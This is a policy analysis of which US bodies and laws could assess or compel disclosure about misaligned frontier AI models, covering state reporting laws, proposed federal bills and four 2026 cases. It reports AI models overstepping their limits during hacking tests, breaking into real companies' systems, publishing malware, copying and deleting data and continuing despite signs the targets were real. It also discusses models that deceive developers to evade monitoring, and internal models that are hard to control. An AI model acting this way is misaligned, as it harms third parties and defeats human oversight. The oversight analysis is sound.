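Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses on any subject about which Congress could legislate, even if they don't suspect a crime. Those subjects include internal models, misalignment and every other hazard from AI, whether or not a foreigner is involved.

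Politics limits a congressional committee's power to compel disclosure more than subject matter does. The majority party normally controls subpoenas, and a company that resists can delay for months while the committee seeks a contempt prosecution or goes to court. Few committees have staff who could judge a model's test results, although committees could ask outside experts. A committee can't order a developer to pause a model, because that would take a new law.

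In 2025 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Alphabet, the parent company of the frontier developer Google, about its contacts with the Biden administration over removing online content. On model safety, however, members of Congress have mostly relied on letters and hearings. Liccardo's letter about Mythos and Fable, for example, went to the Commerce Department and had no legal force.

### State laws on reporting

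California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. In its analysis of the bill, the California Legislature described these as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and said the bill sets no particular safety standards.

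A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement or another suitable public-safety agency within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident covers some forms of misalignment, including loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so a developer doesn't have to report every lie a model tells. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not qualify either.

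The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, an incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The California Legislature also required larger developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must send these summaries every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, and the office keeps them confidential.

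California's Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the federal government, so an intelligence agency or CAISI could learn about a case of deception that way. The law does not require the office to share the reports or require any federal agency to respond. It also does not let the state test a model or order its withdrawal. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The office must report to the legislature every year from January 1, 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

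New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments publication The Paypers. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the law, and the state has already opened registration for developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul said the law builds on California's, so it probably treats internal models similarly.

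Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The yearly audits begin in 2028. An auditor could find problems that a developer had missed or preferred not to report, which incident reporting alone can't reveal.

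### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress could override state AI laws by statute, but its best-known attempt failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill.

Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with those laws.

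An executive order can't repeal a state law, so a developer must keep complying unless a court blocks the law or Congress overrides it. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, and New York was preparing to enforce its own law. If Congress overrode all three laws without replacing their reporting duties, it would remove the only current legal requirement for developers to tell a government body about some of the most serious cases of misalignment.

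### The powers compared

| Body | Power | Hazard covered | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| President, through the Commerce Department | Demand reports under the Defense Production Act | Serious security risks, including evasion of human control under the 2023 order | Required reports until January 2025; no current duty |
| Commerce Department | Require export licenses | Foreign access to sensitive technology | Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 |
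| Defense Department | Exclude a supplier from purchases | Interference with products the government buys | Anthropic, 2026; one designation struck down, one upheld |
| Federal Trade Commission | Demand information; seek remedies for violations | Unfair or deceptive practices and unfair competition | Demands to several developers, mainly about consumers and competition |
| FBI and Justice Department | Searches, grand jury subpoenas, prosecution | Crimes, with or without a foreign link | Apparently no public prosecution of a frontier developer over a model's own actions |
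| Congressional committees | Subpoena documents and witnesses | Any subject of possible legislation | Alphabet, 2025, over online content |
| California | Require incident reports and summaries of internal risk | Catastrophic risks, including some deception by models | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Require safety frameworks and incident reports | Critical safety incidents | Starts January 2027 |
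| Illinois | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits | Similar to California and New York | Starts January 2027; audits from 2028 |

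## Four cases from 2026 and who could assess them

Federal bodies had a clear duty to assess the danger in two of these four cases. In the first, Chinese companies allegedly copied an American model, and such copying is a foreign intelligence subject. In the second, AI models found weaknesses in encryption, which the NSA has to assess to protect classified networks. In the third, American models broke into outside companies' systems during tests. In the fourth, developers withheld models that some of their staff reportedly think are unsafe to release. Several agencies could have examined the models in the last two cases, but none was required to.

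The same six questions apply to each case:

1. What is the hazard?
2. Is there a foreign link?
3. Who has lawful access to the facts?
4. Who has the task of assessing them?
5. Who can compel the developer?
6. Who in fact acted?

An agency has a duty to assess a hazard if a law or the President has given it that task. If it only has permission, it can decline without failing at its job.

### Copying of American models by Chinese companies

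In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude, which means training their own models on its answers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the companies got around this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which they used for more than 16 million exchanges with the model. It attributed roughly 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, so its case was weakest against DeepSeek, the best-known of the three.

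Copying narrows the American lead, which is mainly a commercial and strategic loss. It may also produce a model with much of Claude's ability and few of its safeguards. Someone Claude refuses to help with an attack could then use the copy.

The foreign link is clear because the three companies are foreign organizations, so information about their activities and capabilities is foreign intelligence whether or not the Chinese government directs them. Whether the copying is also a counterintelligence matter is less certain, because querying a commercial product under a false name is not obviously espionage or any other intelligence activity. The answer affects how the FBI would open a case more than what analysts may write.

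Anthropic holds the records that would prove or disprove the allegation, and it can agree to share information about itself. If it is right about who was behind the accounts, the rules on US persons would protect few of the users. An agency would still have to be careful with any account that belonged to an American reseller.

In NSPM-11, a June memorandum, the White House told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States. CAISI also assesses Chinese models, including ones from DeepSeek and Moonshot, but its published tests measure what those models can do, not how the companies trained them.

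Anthropic wants the government's help, so nobody needs to compel it. The Chinese companies are mostly out of reach of American subpoenas, though the Commerce Department could restrict exports to them.

Anthropic acted first, tightening its checks on accounts and saying it was sharing technical evidence with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. In June, the government offered threat intelligence to willing companies through NSPM-11. Former officials told Congress in July that the government had done too little. If they were right, the intelligence agencies' foreign mandate wasn't the reason.

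### Break-ins to real systems during tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models got into real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left them connected. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described the consequences:

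- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to its fictional target. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into outside parties' accounts, then stopped when it realized they were real.
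- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

Other developers had similar trouble. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI said in a report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models from breaking into Hugging Face. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

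Anthropic took some time to decide whether the hazard was misalignment or a badly built test. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When its researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A government body that had relied on the July account would probably have classified the incidents as configuration errors.

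However, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The models were also running without the safeguards that ordinary customers get.

No foreign actor was behind any of the four incidents. On August 4, the British AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Taken literally, the definition of foreign intelligence covers information about a British government test, because the test is a foreign government's activity. But that would justify an interest in the institute rather than the model, and it would be a strange basis for an inquiry into an American company.

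**Access to the facts.** Almost all of the evidence is in the developers' own logs. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents, each affecting a different organization. It missed the January break-in and found it only in August, about seven months later, while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. An outsider without access to the logs would have had little chance of finding the January break-in.

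METR's investigation comes closest to an independent inquiry. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access, including to records from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must consent to an extension. METR can't compel anything, and no law required Anthropic to invite it in.

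No federal body had the task of assessing this case. The FBI could investigate the break-ins as possible crimes, but it chooses its cases and would look for a guilty person. CISA could help the victims and warn others. CAISI could study the models if Anthropic agreed. The NSA's classified tests measure how well a model can hack, but hacking ability was not the main problem here.

Anthropic's follow-up work supports that last point. Its researchers built an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets and tested several models on it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A test of hacking skill alone would not reveal that difference. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about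 what the lower figure means for real systems.

A grand jury or a congressional committee could have demanded the records. State reporting duties may not have covered break-ins that injured nobody.

No federal agency appears to have announced an inquiry into any of these break-ins, though a secret criminal investigation could be under way. The developers investigated themselves, Anthropic notified the affected parties, and the British institute examined its own incident. The closest federal response came in October, when the Super Intelligence Force took up the visa-application incident and began work on a channel for early warnings. The channel would help, but someone would still have to be responsible for judging the reports.

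### Stronger models kept inside the laboratories

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. According to the report, both companies have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

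The hazard is therefore possible misalignment in models that almost nobody outside the companies has seen. Staff opinion is weak evidence of how dangerous a particular model is, since employees disagree and outsiders can't check what they say. Anthropic's break-ins are also evidence that internal models matter, because one of the models that reached other people's accounts was an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5.

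The only clear foreign link is the risk that the model's weights will be stolen. That gives counterintelligence agencies a reason to help guard them, but they can do so without assessing whether the model obeys its developer. An agency might also study how much a thief would gain, which concerns the model's abilities rather than its conduct.

Developers can let CAISI test unreleased models and can bring models to the NSA under the voluntary process for covered frontier models. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and said the administration had rejected or pulled back several models.

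If that is right, the idea that an intelligence agency can't look at American models is badly out of date. However, the article doesn't give a legal basis for the practice, name the models or describe what the NSA looks for. The Anthropic models that went offline in June under export controls could account for some of the withdrawals. Executive Order 14409 created no licensing power, so a developer that accepted a delay was presumably either persuaded or worried about the consequences of refusing.

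VandeHei also wrote that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack-test top models. That claim seems too strong given CAISI's published work, though CAISI is tiny by comparison. Whatever the NSA's skill, nothing public suggests that anyone has told it to find out whether an internal model deceives its developer. Its assigned tests concern hacking.

Congress could subpoena the companies' test results, and California requires large developers to send it summaries of internal risk, but in practice the companies decided what to do. Rugaber and colleagues reported that when the companies signed the September accord, Trump praised them for "tremendous self-policing" and promised to name someone to oversee the agreement. According to Duball, the accord's internal controls include monitoring of capabilities. But an auditor might confirm that a company follows its own rules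 without judging whether the model is safe.

### Weaknesses in encryption

Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said that they had promptly told the government and that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They did not name the affected systems.

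The undisclosed findings are separate from a paper that Anthropic published on November 30, as Johnson (2026) explains in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*. The published paper describes theoretical weaknesses in post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers, but does not provide a practical attack. The undisclosed findings concern methods in use today and, according to the companies, do not affect the post-quantum standards.

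The hazard is that someone could use an AI model, or a method that a model had discovered, to read or forge protected communications. The foreign link is strong. In its December 2 announcement, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted information in the hope of decrypting it later. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials also feared China could steal the companies' work.

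But the NSA would have had the task even without a foreign link, because the national security systems it protects depend on encryption. NIST, the civilian agency that sets encryption standards for the rest of the government, has a similar duty. This is the only one of the four cases in which an intelligence agency and a civilian agency both plainly had to form a judgment.

The companies solved the problem of access by volunteering the information. According to VandeHei, at least three developers, including Google to a lesser extent, told both the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. Because the companies were sharing their own research, the rules on US persons were hardly an obstacle.

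**The official response.** On December 2, the NSA advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to move to post-quantum encryption faster. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA, the White House cyber office and CISA said in a joint statement the same day that the disclosures presented no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies endorsed the NSA's advice.

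NIST (2026) issued its own statement a day later. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the agency expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and promised to retire older ones faster. He adds that it named no affected method and apparently did not address the private disclosures. The civilian agency most directly responsible for public encryption therefore told the public less than the NSA did. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply that week as investors tried to interpret the warnings.

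### Whether the NSA was asking or ordering

The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) states that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. Reuters then reported that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October and that Google had brought such work nearly to a standstill in November.

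On the public evidence, this was a request. None of the reports mentions a written order, a statute or a penalty. VandeHei uses the word "asked" and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. On December 5, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, appealed to cooperation and to the companies' promises in the White House accord. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes his statement, in which he cited no legal power.

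The statement from Anthropic and OpenAI fits this reading, though it is carefully worded. The companies neither confirmed nor denied a request and announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help develop new attacks. They also defended testing models' cryptographic abilities as "best practice" and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. Companies under a binding order would probably have been less willing to argue with it in public.

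The NSA disputes the reports and denies that it is slowing American technology, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). That denial could be true even if the agency asked for a pause in one narrow field. Three news organizations reported such a request from their own sources, so the agency more likely than not made one.

Soghoian writes that the NSA has already "shut down" the research. That may describe the effect, but the accounts describe only a pause at the agency's request. A company that depends on federal contracts and foreign customers might well treat such a request as an order, especially after export controls took two Anthropic models offline in June. But a developer that refused would have broken no rule, and the NSA would have had to find another agency with the power to punish it.

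It is hard to see what legal power the NSA could have used. Its job of protecting national security systems covers government networks, not research in a private laboratory. The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so officials cannot classify a company's own mathematics just because they find it alarming. The NSA has relied on voluntary arrangements in this field before. In 1981, a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that researchers send cryptography papers to the agency for review before publication, and proposed no penalty for those who declined.

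The agency may want something firmer now. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, relays a Reuters report that the NSA has shared three proposals with the companies:

- people in the industry who do sensitive code-breaking work would need government security clearances;
- commercial users would face limits on using AI to find weaknesses in encryption;
- the NSA would get a first look at any significant findings.

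The government could write such terms into contracts with willing companies. It would probably need a new statute to impose them on a developer that refused, and limits on publication would raise First Amendment questions. Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts oppose the controls and think they would harm national security.

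A first look would also put the NSA in an awkward position, because it both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. A weakness that endangers American banks may be useful against a foreign ministry. Soghoian argues that NIST should speak for the government on these matters and that independent cryptographers should be briefed. This is a serious objection to leaving the assessment to the NSA alone, though the assessment is clearly part of the agency's job.

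### The four cases compared

| Question | Copying by Chinese companies | Break-ins during tests | Unreleased internal models | Weaknesses in encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Rivals gain a model's abilities, perhaps without its safeguards | Misaligned models enter real systems | Possible misalignment in the strongest models | Attackers read or forge protected communications |
| Foreign link | Yes | None known | Risk of theft only | Yes, but the NSA's task does not depend on it |
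| Access to the facts | Anthropic, and agencies it chooses to tell | Developers; METR by agreement | Developers; CAISI and the NSA if developers agree | Developers, which told the NSA and CAISI |
| Duty to assess | Director of National Intelligence and foreign intelligence agencies | No federal body | No federal body, as regards misalignment | NSA for national security systems; NIST for civilian standards |
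| Power to compel the developer | Not needed, since Anthropic wants help | Criminal investigators; Congress | Congress; California, for risk summaries | No evident power to stop the research |
| Who acted | Anthropic; later, agencies offering threat intelligence | Developers, METR and the British institute | Developers; reportedly the NSA, on unclear authority | Developers, NSA, CISA, NIST and the White House |

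Misalignment with no foreign link is the combination that leaves no federal body with a duty to assess the model. This holds even after the model has broken into someone's computers, unless an agency protects those computers or plans to adopt the model.

A foreign link would fill only part of the gap. If a Chinese service stole one of the internal models, American agencies would have to assess what China could do with it. They would still have no instruction to find out whether the original, running in an American data center, was deceiving the company that built it.

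## Proposals to give some body the task, and the objections

The FRONTIER Act is probably the most promising way to close the gap in assessing misaligned American models. The bill would require developers to report loss of control to the Commerce Department, and would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors. A President could instead widen the intelligence agencies' mandate, but that would give them little extra access to models and would loosen some limits on studying Americans. The agencies would be more useful helping a civilian tester. None of the proposals below had become law by early December 2026.

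### A wider remit for intelligence agencies

The Office of the National Cyber Director wanted an evaluation center inside the intelligence community, but Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA a role only in testing models' hacking ability. A President could go further by amending Executive Order 12333 to task an agency with assessing dangerous models, regardless of who or what caused the danger.

An executive order could give an agency the missing mission, but it would leave most of the other limits in place, including the CIA's statutory bar on internal security functions and the need for a foreign link before any intelligence wiretap. It also couldn't give the agency new power to compel access, so the agency would see only the models developers chose to show it. Congress could change any of these limits except the constitutional ones.

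A wider mission would also let an agency collect more information about US persons under the existing rules. An agency may collect information needed to protect people's safety, but only if it relates to one of the agency's tasks. If watching for misaligned American models became a task, much more information about American companies would qualify. Drafters could avoid this by limiting the new task to public information and to tests that the developer agrees to.

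### The case for intelligence agencies as assessors

The best argument for using intelligence agencies is that some tests require secret information. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues argue in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024) that the US government must evaluate two threats: what the worst people and governments could do with the most advanced models, and loss of control of a misaligned model. They expect some of this work to need classified data, law enforcement information or readings from government computer systems. A tester who doesn't know what Chinese hackers can already do will struggle to judge how much a model would help them.

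However, the agencies can share what they know about foreign hackers without running the tests. Zelikow and colleagues themselves described the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, as a hub that could do classified work with the security agencies. Knowing how foreign hackers operate is also little help in detecting whether a model is deceiving its developer.

A second argument is that intelligence agencies have secure facilities, which matter because a foreign intelligence service would want to steal an unreleased model. But secure buildings don't necessarily contain enough computing power. The America First Policy Institute reports that US Central Command acquired 28 Nvidia H100 chips for classified work in 2025, and that its chief data officer knew of nothing comparable on the Defense Department's classified networks. Commercial data centers that year had tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.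 The NSA may have far more than Central Command, but it doesn't publish what it has. The Energy Department's laboratories also have secure computers, which a civilian tester could use.

Finally, the Director of National Intelligence has access to the President that CAISI lacks. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A warning from the Director would be harder to ignore than one from CAISI. But access to the President is useful only if the agencies have something to report, and their 2026 threat assessment contained almost nothing specific about loss of control.

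### The case against

Secrecy is the most common objection. Tech Policy Press, the Federation of American Scientists and five Democratic senators have all raised versions of it, because outsiders can't see how the NSA judges models or correct its mistakes. Defenders can reply that publishing detailed hacking tests would help attackers. Civilian control doesn't guarantee openness either, since officials told CAISI to pause its public reports in June. Congress could require an unclassified summary from whichever body did the work, as it does for the Annual Threat Assessment.

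The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that the government has a history of spying on Americans, some of which the Church Committee documented. Supporters of an intelligence role can answer that testing a model with the agency's own prompts doesn't expose anyone's private messages. That is a good defense of testing, but an agency with a duty to find misalignment would soon want the developer's internal records too.

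Intelligence agencies may also look for an adversary where there isn't one, because their system for assigning work is built around foreign actors. In Ferren and Nguyen, Nguyen makes the related criticism that the national security community "tends to see risk everywhere" because it lacks the technical depth to separate new threats from familiar ones. He adds that it has no established methods for evaluating AI systems.

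But the agencies can assess a danger without naming an enemy, as they did with quantum computers and as the NSA does when it protects classified networks. They could probably learn to do the same for AI, though they would need staff who understand how models go wrong.

The Commerce Department officials' warning that developers would stop cooperating with intelligence agencies looks overstated so far. But large companies objected when the NSA proposed controls on AI research in cryptography, so they may cooperate only while the agency asks for little, and they might treat a civilian tester the same way. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 Center for a New American Security report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, predicts that voluntary sharing will become inadequate as transparency becomes more burdensome for companies.

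### A statutory CAISI with more money or a new home

Congress could strengthen the civilian side instead. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which would establish CAISI in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. If the bill became law, a Commerce Secretary could no longer abolish the center or drop its main duties by memorandum.

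The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The bill's sponsor, Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the amount insufficient and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Transformer attributes the low figure to a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The America First Policy Institute, whose views on AI are close to the Trump administration's, wants $50 million to $100 million a year, so support for a bigger CAISI isn't confined to Democrats.

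Most of the bill would let CAISI continue its current work, with voluntary testing. One amendment is more relevant to misalignment because it would have CAISI assess trends in autonomous AI research and development. If AI systems start doing that research with little supervision, their developers may find it harder to notice problems. But assessing trends would not show whether a particular model can be trusted with the work.

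The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and get more powers. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State department, because Commerce's main job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with judging whether an American product is safe. Energy looks the most suitable. It has scientists with clearances, and moving there would not make CAISI part of the intelligence community, because the department's only member of that community is its Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence. A move to Defense would also be legal, but it would strengthen the Commerce officials' argument that foreign governments will see American safety testing as a weapon.

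Executive Order 12333 would put few limits on a CAISI established by statute, but this bill would not let the center compel a developer to hand over a model.

### The British comparison

The UK AI Security Institute is the closest foreign example of a stronger CAISI. It is part of Britain's science and technology department, has no regulatory powers, and tests American models with the developers' permission.

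CAISI and the British institute differ most clearly in money and staff. ABC News' comparison implies a British budget of about $80 million a year, and Transformer's implies nearly $90 million. The America First Policy Institute counts 20 to 30 full-time employees at CAISI, which is less than a third of the British institute's staff, according to Transformer.

The institute also has close ties to intelligence and to the prime minister. Its interim director is from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Developers have kept cooperating with it despite these links.

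The British institute's published results are more useful to outsiders than CAISI's. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws privately, in which case this comparison understates its work. But in August the British institute also published a finding about misalignment in Mythos 5, an American model, and CAISI has published nothing similar since it was renamed.

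A bigger budget alone might not make CAISI as open as the British institute, which, as a foreign government body, has less reason to worry about embarrassing an American company. But the institute can't substitute for an American body, because it has no duty to warn US officials, and developers could withdraw its access.

### Mandatory disclosure and licensed outside auditors

Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first put their plans into a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have given CAISI $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029, plus license fees, and ended the center's authorities after three years, according to Roll Call. Developers would have reported serious incidents to CAISI's director, who would also have licensed outside auditors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft ran into trouble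 because it would have overridden many state laws, so its sponsors began moving parts of it separately.

The most important part became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which six members from both parties introduced in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets heavier duties for bigger developers:

- Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.
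- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a risk framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the framework. It would normally send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from its internal models every three months.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". These assessors would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and report to the department at least every six months.

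If the assessors found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violators could be fined up to $10 million a day, and people who willfully broke an order could go to prison. This would be the first federal power designed to stop a dangerous model whether or not foreigners could get it.

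The FRONTIER Act would cover misalignment better than any current federal law. Its list of incidents includes loss of control and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Unlike California's law, it would count loss of control even if no one was injured, so this year's break-ins during tests might have qualified. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a developer could argue that a model pursuing its assigned exercise against the wrong target was never out of control.

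Commerce would have to review every incident report from a developer, which comes close to the missing federal duty. But the assessors would mainly judge whether the company manages its risks adequately, and no provision requires a government scientist to run the model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, objects that officials could see a lot but act only on large events. An emergency order requires an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. A model that lied to its developer without coming near that threshold would lead to a report and perhaps an extra assessment, but not a suspension.

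The emergency power would also be exclusive, so no other part of the government, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder for the NSA to hold back a model informally, if it is doing so now. It might not prevent another export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June, because the Commerce Department could cite concerns about foreign military intelligence rather than catastrophic risk.

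The three bills differ in whom they would put in charge and how they would pay for the work.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would be in charge | CAISI, under a new name | CAISI's director | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Authorized money | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus license fees | None, apart from registration fees |
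| Demands on developers | Testing stays voluntary | Disclosure, incident reports and licensed auditors | The same, plus emergency orders |
| Status | Approved by House Science Committee in June | Sponsors moved to separate bills | Pending in committee |

Critics have found several weaknesses in the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the only basis for the new Under Secretary's post is one line in the definitions. The bill doesn't mention CAISI, so Congress would probably have to pass the AI Security and Innovation Act as well, or find some other way to give the Under Secretary staff and money. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models more cheaply.

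Another worry is that developers would choose and pay their own assessors. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, answers that the government could revoke an assessor's license if its work proved faulty. Under the bill, an assessor could keep its license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, adds that licensing assessors is more flexible than writing technical standards into law. The government's auditors would also report each year on whether the assessors were independent.

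ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations and would override state safeguards. The bill's sponsors reply that developers need one national standard, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports. The effect on California's law isn't entirely clear, because the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and lawyers could dispute whether an existing law counts as new.

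This option avoids most of the legal problems that Executive Order 12333 raises because a civilian department would do the work under a statute. Any transfer of reports to intelligence agencies would still raise questions about the agencies' missions and US persons. The bill names no intelligence agency as an assessor and restricts incident reports to officials with a need to know.

### Civilian assessment with foreign threat information

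The fourth option needs no new law. Civilians would assess American models, and intelligence agencies would tell the assessors what foreign governments and hackers were trying to do. CAISI could then build more realistic tests, and developers could protect their models better.

The America First Policy Institute comes closest to proposing this. Its plan would have CAISI work with intelligence agencies to share threat information with industry, and help the agencies decide what to collect about foreign AI. CAISI would also send a quarterly report, with a classified annex, to the Director of National Intelligence and other senior officials. The report would cover international competition, so it might not mention misalignment in American models. Egan and her coauthors would go further and make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks in general, with a plan for compulsory testing if voluntary methods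 failed.

Civilians could also pass information to intelligence analysts. The Director could use the "advisory tasking" power in section 1.3(b)(18) of Executive Order 12333 to ask Commerce what its testers had found about deception in American models. Analysts could then use the answer in a warning to the President without investigating the developer themselves.

The Director can ask Commerce for information but can't order CAISI to test a model and can't make a developer cooperate. Trade secret laws and CAISI's agreements may restrict what it can pass on. CAISI is also so small that it already struggles with requests from intelligence agencies.

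Nguyen makes the best case for keeping the roles distinct. He argues that developers tend to see existential risk everywhere but lack the national security experience to judge which risks officials can act on, while security officials lack technical depth. He thinks honest exchange under the voluntary framework can correct both weaknesses. That seems right for hacking and weapons, where each side has some of the necessary knowledge. For misalignment, the developer has nearly all the evidence, so the civilian tester's access matters much more than what the intelligence agencies can contribute.

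### The view that no new federal assessment is needed

Within the administration, David Sacks comes closest to this view, because he expects Chinese and other models to have advanced hacking abilities soon. Some Republicans said the Great American AI Act draft could undermine innovation, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, from the Washington Examiner, describes industry complaints about the draft's audits and data sharing. Supporters of this view can add that the leading companies have accepted controls and outside audits under the White House accord, and that ordinary criminal and consumer law still applies to them.

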